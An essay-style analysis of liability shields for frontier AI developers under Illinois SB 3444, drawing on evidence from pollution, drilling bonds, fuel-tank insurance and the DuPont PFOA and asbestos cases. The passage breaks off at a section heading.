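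A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would have been a crime if a human had done it. The bill therefore protected developers from liability for only some disasters of that size, but these included disasters caused by rogue agents, for which Bessent and Ball would both hold developers responsible.

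The first condition was that the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not have removed its protection. The second was that it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on the model at release. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for critical harms, what risk thresholds it used and how it would respond, but the bill set no minimum standard of safety. Developers could redact trade secrets, and could skip the publications for a new model if they did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one they had already evaluated in a similar way.

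A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI had already written to California's governor about recognising such frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

OpenAI supported the bill in April. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said such approaches reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Quartz (2026). In testimony, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework.

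Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that a good transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and incident reporting, and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Weil called the approach of the bill Anthropic opposed "pretty indefensible".

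OpenAI then gave Munis a statement that emphasised transparency. The company cited its work with lawmakers on safety frameworks and penalties in California and New York, and said it hoped state laws would inform a national one.

The bill never came to a vote. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills on May 22. A week later, the legislature passed another bill, SB 315. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it would require large developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and undergo annual independent audits. SB 315 made transparency a duty rather than a way to earn protection, as publishing a safety protocol had been under SB 3444. By September, Scott Wiener's office's *Lawmakers Behind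 State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) counted Illinois among three states with strong frontier AI safety laws.

SB 3444's threshold would have created a perverse incentive. If a careless developer's agent criminally destroyed $900 million of property, the owners could sue, but the developer would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion, so it would lose money by keeping the damage below the threshold. As an option for his own scheme, Ball suggests the opposite, a safe harbour for developers in incidents below, for example, $500 million in damage, with less protection or none above that.

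### What protection removes and what it can buy

A liability shield removes a developer's future cost but leaves its present gain. In the earlier example, a strictly liable company that could pay for the whole disaster would hold the model back, but the same company would release the model if it had a shield.

Defenders of liability limits can reply that the company with $30 billion releases either way. Damages beyond its assets do not deter it, so the public gives up little by waiving them and may get safety work in return. Ball argues more broadly that liability only weakly deters catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

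This reply supports a cap on liability better than an exemption. The $30 billion company could pay for a $20 billion disaster in full. If a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of that disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, a strictly liable company would take the precaution because it would save $200 million in expected damages. A company protected by SB 3444 would save nothing. A cap near the company's assets would preserve the incentive to take the precaution.

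Conditions on liability protection can make companies more careful, but a company will not spend more to earn protection than it expects to lose without it. Suppose a strictly liable company with $30 billion could escape all liability by running the earlier safety test, which costs $500 million and halves the added risk of a $200 billion disaster.

| What the company expects without protection | The most it would spend to get protection | Does it run the test? |
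|---|---|---|
| Certain and immediate liability | $600 million | Yes |
| An even chance of escaping liability | $300 million | No |
| Also payment eight years later | About $140 million | No |

In the first row, the shield makes the public safer because it leads the company to run a test that strict liability alone would not, and the test prevents $2 billion of expected harm. In the other rows, delay and doubt have already reduced the expected cost of liability so much that the company won't spend $500 million to remove it. If managers ignore the risk of catastrophe, as Ball suggests, they will also give up little for protection against it. A company in any row could afford to accept SB 3444's conditions, but mostly because they required so little.

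Negligence law already gives companies a reason to run the test, since a company that has taken reasonable care owes no damages for negligence. A certificate would mainly add certainty about liability before release, which could be very valuable to a developer that fears an unpredictable jury.

A legislature could also require the test and leave the company liable for the remaining harm. Ball doubts that a government regulator would have the money or technical skill to do this well, and he expects every profession that AI threatens to lobby the regulator. But private certifiers could run compulsory tests too, so his doubts about government do not by themselves justify a liability shield.

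## Do companies take more risk when they cannot pay?

Shavell predicted that a firm unable to pay for a disaster would do too little to prevent one. Most proposals for AI assume he was right, whether they would require developers to buy insurance, charge their competitors or put a regulator in charge. Economists have tested the prediction mainly on pollution, because polluters often go out of business before anyone cleans up after them. The best studies look at a change in the law that made clean-up costs easier or harder to avoid, and compare the firms it affected with similar firms it did not affect.

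Accidents could become rarer once firms have to pay for them because the same firms take more care, because hazardous work moves from firms with little to lose to firms that can pay, or because the industry does less of the work. The reason matters for AI, since a rule that works by driving out tiny companies would achieve little in an industry led by a few large ones.

### Less care at the same plants

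Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US government can make the owners and operators of a contaminated site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which may be more than the company running the site owns. If that company was a subsidiary, its parent's liability used to depend on which regional appeal court covered the site. Four of the eleven courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and three held it liable if it merely had the power to do so. The other four held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent is now liable only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself.

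The ruling gave parents new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups and found that toxic ground pollution, the kind that Superfund mostly covers, rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents had gained protection. The sample runs from 1994 to 2003 and includes the subsidiaries of 6,953 parent companies. The main estimates control for anything that affected a whole company, or every user of a particular chemical, in a given year.

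Extra production does not seem to explain the increase in pollution, since Akey and Appel found no clear change in the plants' output or employment. The plants did make fewer improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment to waste less material. The 2020 version of the paper reports a fall of 15–17 percent in its introduction and 16–35 percent in its results. The study follows the same plants over time, so the work had not moved to other companies. A regional boom is also an unlikely explanation, because pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, which did not benefit from the ruling.

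The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers. This fits the theory, because a parent needs protection only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Among publicly traded parents, the increase was about three times as large for those closer to financial distress. But large companies responded too, with pollution rising by about 17 percent at plants with publicly traded parents, mainly where executives stood to gain most from a more volatile share price. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons, because the plants in each subgroup also differed in other ways.

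The main result also has weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution, so the average covers many plants that never pollute the ground. Plants in the seven circuits had also been doing more to prevent pollution before the ruling, so they had more prevention to cut. Research on companies near bankruptcy is divided too. Akey and Appel cite several studies in which such companies took more risk and several with evidence against this.

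### Passing the hazard to a smaller firm

A firm can also avoid a future bill by having someone else do the dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. Because the damages are large and the delay gives firms time to reorganize, a big manufacturer has a reason to hand the hazardous stage of production to a separate small company. If workers fall ill decades later, that company may own very little or no longer exist.

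Ringleb and Wiggins tested this idea with a statistical analysis of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. Liability rules changed in the early 1970s, and more small firms entered hazardous industries as exposure to liability grew. In a book chapter, they link the rule changes to substantial changes in the rate of entry, and suggest that moving hazardous work to small firms may be a significant problem. But counting new firms is an indirect test, because small firms enter an industry for many reasons and their number does not show whether the work became more dangerous after it moved.

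Later evidence is less clear about the number of small firms. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares US states, and the same states over time, by whether polluters were strictly liable. It finds that strict liability made accidental releases of toxic chemicals rarer and less severe. This result appears only when the analysis accounts for the possibility that a bad accident record leads a state to adopt strict liability. Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Strict liability may therefore reduce harm overall even if some hazardous work moves to firms that cannot pay.

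Oil and gas wells allow a more direct test, because researchers can follow each well from one owner to the next. When a well stops producing, somebody has to seal, or "plug," it so it doesn't leak methane and contaminate groundwater. This typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-revenue wells are sold especially often and tend to go to low-revenue firms. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells that were not sold, but its owner is less likely to plug it.

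*Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent of wells change operator in a typical year. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that were sold were 5 percentage points less likely than unsold wells to have been plugged five years later.

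Whether a well gets plugged depends on the sale as well as the size of the buyer. A well that a small firm had kept was about 4 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that a large firm had kept. A well that a large firm had sold to a small firm was about 9 points less likely to be plugged than one that a large firm had kept.

Sellers may have honest reasons for these deals. Small firms often have lower operating costs, so they can run an old well profitably for longer. Sellers may also choose the wells that would have been hardest to plug whoever owned them. The study is therefore stronger evidence of where unplugged wells end up than of why their owners sold them.

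In 2015, for example, a small New Mexico company called Remnant took over several hundred wells that larger companies had drilled decades earlier, ProPublica reports. It filed for bankruptcy protection within four years. A few of the 401 remaining wells still pump oil, but more are idle.

### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, to make it harder for firms to avoid liability through bankruptcy. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the change to measure what happens when liability is harder to avoid.

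Many of the smallest firms left the industry. The table, based on Boomhower's online appendix, gives the estimated share of producers that left in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it took effect. Both years run from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
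| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The Texas producers were very small businesses. A fifth had revenue below about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. Plugging one dry well could cost many of them more than they earned in a year.

Boomhower compared firms that already needed a bond with firms that did not yet need one in the same month. Output at the smaller 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent once they needed a bond. Total output fell by less, because other firms took over some of the oil production. Among the smallest 60 percent of firms, 15.6 percent of leases went to a new operator during the changeover year, compared with 9 percent in the adjacent years. For their best leases, the rate rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production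 stopped, and Boomhower thinks its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

After the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 0.025 unplugged wells for every lease they had operated, down from about 0.08 before it. The total number of wells abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by nearly a quarter relative to the number of leases. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

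A national change in the oil business could have produced some of these results, so Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana. In this comparison, the increase in exits and the fall in abandonment were about as large as before. The estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 percent, with a wide margin of error. He also checked Texas's eight other rule changes for drillers in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

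It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from better care. American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry. For abandoned wells, the "before" group also includes firms that quit to avoid posting a bond, so the comparison mixes the departure of the worst firms with any change in those that stayed. Another problem is that the estimates for violations and blowouts date the change from June 2001, when the law passed, but no firm needed a bond until nine months later. Firms may have cleaned up early to get a better price from bond providers, who looked at their safety records, but the data cannot confirm this. Boomhower also could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms.

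### Fuel tanks under private insurance and state funds

Texas drillers went from no bond to a compulsory one, while American petrol stations allow a comparison between insurance that costs more for riskier firms and insurance that costs every firm the same. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines after a leak do not deter small firms that can declare bankruptcy, and that safety rules fail because regulators cannot inspect every firm. Regulators can check an insurance certificate more easily than the condition of a buried tank. The paper reports that insurance reduced toxic releases from underground tanks.

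The companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), describes how states covered tank owners for leaks. In the late 1980s, federal rules required owners to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Many states set up funds that provided this cover for a nominal fee, typically $100 a tank, and paid for most of the cost through a fuel tax. The fee was the same for new and rusting tanks. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 the state's tank owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

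Private insurers based their premiums on risk. One charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Leaks then fell more in Michigan than in the neighbouring states.

| | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
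| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. They compare the falls in absolute terms, which makes the effect look larger because Michigan started with the most leaks. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as that of Illinois, Michigan would have had about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. On that basis, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks. The effect is still large, but it comes from a single state, and something else about Michigan may have contributed.

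Between 1990 and 2003, the proportion of petrol stations still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so the difference does not come from Michigan closing more of them. In Illinois, many stations closed abruptly in 1999, after the federal deadline for upgrading old tanks. Michigan had no such drop because most of its substandard stations had already closed or upgraded, which is what we would expect if Trout's argument about yearly premiums is right.

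Leaks at sites still in use also fell more in Michigan (34 percent) than in Illinois (22 percent). These figures combine the effects of owners replacing bad tanks and closing their worst sites. They are also less reliable than the totals, because Illinois had no installation date for 53 percent of its tanks.

Owners in Illinois had generous cover at the taxpayer's expense, which creates its own moral hazard. Michigan's experience is therefore good evidence that pricing by risk makes insured firms more careful. It is weaker evidence on whether insured firms are more careful than firms with no cover and few assets, because the study does not compare insured firms with uninsured ones.

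### Bonds that cover a fraction of the cost

In Texas, an operator that bonds its oil and gas wells individually posts $2 per foot of depth, according to Oil & Gas Watch. In 2024, state regulators put the average cost of plugging at about $16 per foot, and at $46.48 in one part of West Texas. A bond at that rate covers about an eighth of the average cost. The energy research institute IEEFA reports that the state expected to spend $202 million on plugging the orphan wells it had approved for public funding, the highest figure in the programme's history. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) cites an estimate that operators had also left at least 15,913 documented orphan wells on federal or tribal land by the end of 2021.

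These figures are consistent with Boomhower's findings. A small bond can drive out the weakest operators and leave the rest with a reason to abandon an expensive well. An operator with nothing else to lose gains $14 by forfeiting a $2 bond to avoid a $16 bill.

Recent reforms try to fix this in different ways. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). This gives the riskiest firms more to lose. In Texas, a new bill would require operators to plug wells that had been inactive for at least 15 years (Texas Tribune, 2025). That deadline would not increase what the riskiest firms stand to lose, but it would make plugging costs due while there may still be an owner to pay them.

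### Which effects could reach AI developers

The loss of care that Akey and Appel measured is the effect most likely to apply to large AI developers. It can arise at a company of any size that could owe more than it can lose. In the earlier example, the company with $30 billion could cover 15 percent of a $200 billion disaster, close to the share of the average plugging cost that a Texas bond covers. The same company could pay for a $1 billion accident in full, and the studies give no reason to expect it to be careless about one. A large developer might therefore take good care to prevent ordinary accidents but too little to prevent catastrophes.

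A fast-growing company has large future profits to lose, which in Evans and Gilpatric's model can make it more careful. But venture capital funds may tolerate more risk because they hold shares in many companies and can accept that some will fail. Shares and options may also reward executives for taking risks, and Akey and Appel found the strongest response at companies where executives' pay did so. These are reasons to expect an effect in venture-backed companies, but none of the studies looked at such companies.

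Hazardous work can move to firms with little to lose only if those firms can do it. A company with a few thousand dollars can buy an old well but cannot train a frontier model. Small firms can, however, build agents on someone else's model or adapt one that anyone can download. If the law made developers liable only for harm from their own use of a model, they would have a reason to leave the riskiest uses to start-ups, much as Ringleb and Wiggins feared manufacturers would. If developers were also liable for their customers' use, they would lose that reason and might bring the work in-house, as Kahn expects. A large developer could also use a subsidiary with few assets, and the response to Bestfoods suggests that parent companies take advantage of such protection when courts allow it.

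The evidence that liability reduces overall activity comes mostly from small firms. The Texas bond requirement drove out businesses that found the bond a serious expense, but the largest fifth of producers left at the same rate as before. A requirement that leading AI developers could easily meet would probably not make them do less either. Plants whose parent companies gained protection from the Bestfoods decision did not produce more, so their output gives no sign that large companies adjust production to liability. None of this shows whether a large company would give up a profitable but dangerous product if it faced a much bigger bill. An AI developer faces that choice when it decides whether to release a model.

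## Does a cost that may come decades later change today's decision?

Many of the oil drillers and petrol stations in the previous section were too poor to pay for the damage they caused. DuPont, one of the largest American chemical companies, paid more than $1 billion over a chemical called PFOA and stayed solvent. Its case is therefore a better test of how delayed costs and doubt about getting caught affect the decisions of a company that can afford to pay.

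### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013. Lawsuits uncovered thousands of the company's internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales (2026) used in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct a May 1984 meeting at its headquarters.

By then, DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, could kill dogs, and built up in the human body. In 1981, DuPont's supplier 3M reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities. In 1984, its employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in it.

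The heads of nine DuPont business units considered whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but feared for a very profitable business. They chose to carry on as before, and DuPont more than doubled production.

### The calculation

Shapira and Zingales ask which option would have been best for shareholders if the managers had known exactly how much DuPont would pay once caught. They convert all amounts into 1984 dollars.

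| Option | Cost to DuPont | Harm to neighbours' health |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profits | No further emissions |
| Burn the waste | $18.8 million | Much reduced |
| Carry on | About $100 million, if caught | At least $369 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived closest to the plant and leaves out environmental damage. Even so, it is almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator, which DuPont's staff had priced at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.

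DuPont's payments began with a $200,000 state fine in 1997. In 2005, it settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, plus a health study and medical monitoring that Shapira and Zingales value at about $350 million. It also paid the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million that year for failing to disclose what it knew. In 2017, it settled about 3,500 injury claims for $670 million. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 percent a year, the rate on short-term government debt that year, these payments total about $100 million.

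The incinerator was worth buying only if the chance of detection exceeded 18.8 ÷ 100, or about 19 percent. Stopping was never worthwhile for shareholders, because even certain punishment would have cost them far less than the profits they would have lost by stopping.

Shapira and Zingales sum this up by writing that $1 billion paid in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. At their rate, it was worth only about $46 million. The total is still close to $100 million because more than two-thirds of it comes from the 2005 settlements, which arrived twelve years earlier. If every payment had come ten years sooner, the total would have been about $255 million and the break-even chance 7.4 percent. With twenty years less delay, the figures would have been about $650 million and 2.9 percent. (The article gives $746 million and 2.5 percent, which do not fit its own discount rate.)

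The 19 percent is also based on the assumption that the incinerator would have prevented every payment. But by 1984, the plant had been releasing PFOA for 33 years, and the incinerator could not have undone those releases. If it had prevented only half of the payments, the break-even chance would rise to about 38 percent. Including damage to DuPont's reputation, which the calculation sets at zero, would lower the break-even chance.

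The managers had even less to fear than the shareholders. When the news broke in the early 2000s, the key decision-makers from the 1980s were dead, retired or not mentioned in the press. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage for all thirty of DuPont's 1984 directors and found only one mentioned, for helping design a federal law on chemicals.

### How likely was detection?

Nobody knows what chance of detection the executives assumed. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19 percent, partly because regulators were missing so much. When the EPA offered reduced penalties in 1991 for late reports of chemical risks, companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

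They also describe four pieces of bad luck for DuPont. Through a family connection, a farmer whose cattle were dying found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's own lawyers wrote frankly about PFOA in emails, not realising that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers spent $70 million of settlement money on blood tests and interviews, which led to a study of 65,000 people. If each event had an even chance, all four would have happened about 6 percent of the time.

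That multiplication gives the chance of only one route to detection, but DuPont had to worry about every route. For example, the farmer's lawyer got his lead from 3M's announcement in 2000 that it would phase out PFOA, which came after a 3M employee had reported concerns to the regulator. The same announcement might have led someone else to DuPont. The last three events also did more to raise the damages than to expose the pollution. This partly restores the argument, because a manager who expected smaller damages would have needed a higher chance of detection to justify the incinerator. Polluting plausibly looked like a good bet in 1984, but the four events do not prove it.

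### Chemours and the later settlements

In 2015, shortly before the first injury trial, DuPont moved its performance chemicals business into a new company, Chemours, and gave the Chemours shares to its own shareholders. Chemours took on the PFOA liabilities. A spin-off can leave victims with a claim against only the smaller company, although Shapira and Zingales do not say this was DuPont's main reason for the spin-off.

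The separation gave DuPont limited protection. The judge in the injury cases warned that the spin-off would not necessarily shield the company, and DuPont and Chemours each paid half of the 2017 settlement. In 2019, Chemours sued DuPont, complaining that DuPont had estimated the maximum cost of those cases at $128 million before the spin-off. The Delaware courts sent the dispute to arbitration. Under a 2021 agreement, Chemours pays half of such costs, and DuPont and Corteva, an agricultural company that later split from it, share the rest. In 2022, North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that the state could sue DuPont's successors because they had taken on the old company's liabilities.

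Courts can also undo a transfer that a company makes to keep assets from its creditors. The oil company Kerr-McGee spun off its chemical business, Tronox, in 2006 and left it with decades of environmental liabilities. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. A judge found the transfer fraudulent, and Kerr-McGee's new owner settled for $5.15 billion in 2014. But creditors usually have only about four years to challenge a transfer under state law, and that deadline may pass before latent harm appears.

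Since 2017, PFOA and related chemicals, known together as PFAS, have cost the DuPont companies much more. In June 2026, Chemours agreed to pay $450 million in the first federal enforcement settlement with a PFAS manufacturer. *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'* (Daly, 2026) reports that only $22.5 million of this is a penalty. Most of the rest pays for clean drinking water, pollution controls and measures to limit discharges. In September, Chemours, DuPont and Corteva settled with North Carolina. Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) puts that settlement at $455 million, while Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC* gives a total of $590 million.

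The last column below discounts each settlement to 1984 at 9.8 percent, as if the companies had paid it all at once.

| Settlement | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Public water systems, 2023 | $1.185 billion | $31 million |
| New Jersey, 2025 | $875 million over 25 years, plus clean-up | $19 million |
| Federal government, 2026 | About $450 million | $9 million |
| North Carolina, 2026 | $455 million over 15 years | $9 million |

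Adding all four new settlements to the earlier payments would lower the break-even chance of detection from 19 to about 11 percent. This figure is rough because it leaves out New Jersey's clean-up costs, counts money for other chemicals and sites, and ignores that the companies have years to pay. By the same estimate, almost $3 billion in new settlements adds less than $70 million to the cost a manager would have had to weigh in 1984.

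### Asbestos and the Manville trust

Asbestos diseases usually appear 20 to 40 years after a person breathes in the fibres. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, had evidence of the danger long before the mass lawsuits. In the 1930s, its lawyer corresponded with the head of another asbestos firm about keeping the subject out of a trade magazine. In 1949, a company doctor advised against telling employees who could still work that their X-rays showed early lung damage.

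Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, with about 16,500 suits pending. It was solvent on paper, with a net worth of about $1.1 billion, but expected future claims to exceed that. Under the court-approved plan, a trust took over the claims in exchange for cash, insurance money and a large part of the company's shares. The company stayed in business, free of the claims.

The trust opened in 1988. By 1990, it had received about 150,000 claims, far more than its planners had expected over its whole life, and it was running out of cash. Since 1995, it has paid between 5 and 10 percent of the value it assigns to each claim. Other asbestos companies set up similar trusts, and the Government Accountability Office counted 60 in 2011, with about $37 billion in assets. A 2010 RAND study found that the median trust paid 25 percent of a claim's value. Victims often collect from several trusts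 and also sue solvent companies, so these percentages do not measure how much of their total loss they recover.

The people who owned Johns-Manville in the 1980s lost much of their investment, and the victims bore most of the remaining cost. Because the liability came decades later, shareholders who had collected dividends in the 1940s and then sold their shares paid none of it.

### Bankruptcy for companies that can pay

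In 1994, Congress wrote the Manville arrangement into bankruptcy law. If 75 percent of current asbestos claimants vote for a plan that meets the law's other conditions, a court can send every future claim to a trust. Some profitable companies have tried to get this protection without going bankrupt themselves.

In what critics call the "Texas two-step", a company uses a state law to divide in two. One company keeps the business, and the other takes the lawsuits, with a promise of money to pay the claims. The second company then files for bankruptcy and asks the court to halt suits against its parent too.

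Johnson & Johnson (J&J) did this in 2021 to deal with claims that asbestos in its talc powder had caused cancer. The bankruptcy filings paused most trials for nearly two years. In January 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of the new subsidiary's bankruptcy because the subsidiary was not in financial distress: it could draw on about $61.5 billion from the group. The case was dismissed that April, and the subsidiary filed again within hours. A judge dismissed the second case in July.

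A third attempt, in Texas, used a subsidiary called Red River Talc. A judge rejected its $9 billion plan in 2025, and J&J did not appeal (Chapman, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*). The judge found serious faults in the vote and thought the plan released too many other parties from liability.

Courts elsewhere have been more receptive. In 2023, the appeals court that covers North Carolina upheld an order protecting the paper company Georgia-Pacific from asbestos suits while its subsidiary Bestwall was in bankruptcy, where it had been since 2017. A company's chance of delaying suits for years therefore depends partly on where its subsidiary files.

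In July 2026, J&J offered $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims if at least 95 percent of claimants take part. It would pay up to $3 billion in 2027 and nothing more until 2028. Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026) reports that the company had faced about 76,000 suits and had set aside $11 billion.

Treating victims equally does not require letting a rich company into bankruptcy, since the 2026 offer would also pay claimants through one settlement. Defenders of the bankruptcy route argue that a single fund treats victims more equally than juries do, and jury verdicts have varied. In October 2025, a California jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that J&J had not been negligent in selling talc to three women who died of ovarian cancer, according to Law360's *J&J Cleared Of Talc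 Liability In LA Bellwether Trial*.

J&J denies that its powder ever contained asbestos or caused cancer. Its cases show how a company can delay or limit claims once people file them, but they are poor evidence that anyone chose decades earlier to sell a dangerous product and pay later.

### Time limits on suits

A statute of limitations gives victims a fixed period to sue, often two or three years for a personal injury. If that period starts at exposure, someone who develops an asbestos disease loses the right to sue long before falling ill. New York applied this rule to toxic exposure until 1986, when its legislature changed the law and reopened some expired claims for a year.

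Under the discovery rule, the time limit for suing starts when victims know, or reasonably should know, that they have been hurt. In many states, it doesn't start until victims could also have linked the injury to its cause. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), which involved a railway worker who had breathed in silica dust for about thirty years. The railway argued that his time to sue had run out before he knew he was ill. The Court rejected this argument, saying it would leave him with only a "delusive remedy".

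Many states also have a statute of repose, which ends liability a fixed number of years after the defendant's last act or the sale of the product, even if no one has discovered the harm. Supporters argue that witnesses die and records disappear, and that companies and insurers need their liability to end at some point.

Residents of North Carolina learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, 22 years after the company they blamed had sold the site. Federal law started the time limit for suing when they discovered the harm. But in *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this rule did not override the state's statute of repose, which barred claims brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act. North Carolina then exempted groundwater claims from that statute. The European Union's new product liability directive allows a longer cut-off period for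 latent injuries than for others.

The discovery rule can allow a claim decades later, but a company deciding today still discounts its cost. A statute of repose reduces the expected cost of any claim made after the deadline to zero, however large the harm. Such a statute would have helped DuPont less than a company that had stopped polluting, because DuPont kept releasing PFOA until 2013 and each release could restart the time limit.

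### Calculation or ignorance?

Doubt about the harm may have influenced DuPont's decision more than delay did. A memo on the 1984 meeting records a "consensus" that PFOA was not a health hazard at low, long-term exposure. DuPont learned only in 1988 that the chemical caused cancer in animals, and the panel of scientists that linked it to six human diseases finished its work in 2012. Shapira and Zingales accept that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone.

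The article cites insiders who called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", as evidence that managers expected a heavy penalty. But it dates the phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what the executives expected in 1984.

The law also changed after some of these decisions. When Johns-Manville was selling asbestos in the 1940s, injured workers could usually claim only limited compensation from their employers. A federal appeals court first held asbestos manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn workers in 1973. A manager in the 1940s might therefore have expected to pay little even if the diseases had appeared the next day. This explanation is weaker for DuPont, because a company that poisoned its neighbours' water could already expect a lawsuit in 1984, although it could not easily have foreseen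 the right to sue for medical monitoring.

Several kinds of document would help to separate calculation from ignorance:

- An estimate of future damages and the chance of paying them, set beside the cost of prevention, would be the best evidence of calculation. The 1984 memo prices the incinerator, but Shapira and Zingales do not report any estimate of the chance of getting caught.
- Requests for further research, and the reasons for refusing them, would show whether managers wanted to know more. In 1991, DuPont's executives turned down a study of PFOA's effects, deciding to "do the study after we are sued".
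- Rules about record-keeping can show whether a company expected trouble. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid a paper trail about PFOA, and recipients of one 1994 memo had to return their numbered copies for shredding.
- Safety limits for different groups would show whether managers took more care where a claim was likely to come soon. The 1984 memo compares employees' exposure with the company's limits but contains no such check for the people drinking the water.

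Most of this evidence suggests that the company was not simply ignorant, though the refusal of research and the shredding came years after the meeting. The contrast between workers and neighbours already existed in 1984. The company could have been responding to the nearer liability, but workers were also more heavily exposed, so concern for their health would explain the contrast too. The memo left out important facts about PFOA, and the chief executive apparently did not know how serious the problem was. The company may have avoided learning enough to make a proper calculation.

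Shapira and Zingales have posted the 1984 memo and nine other documents online. More documents might not settle the question, because a company that discourages written records can have as little on file about a risk as one that never considered it.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

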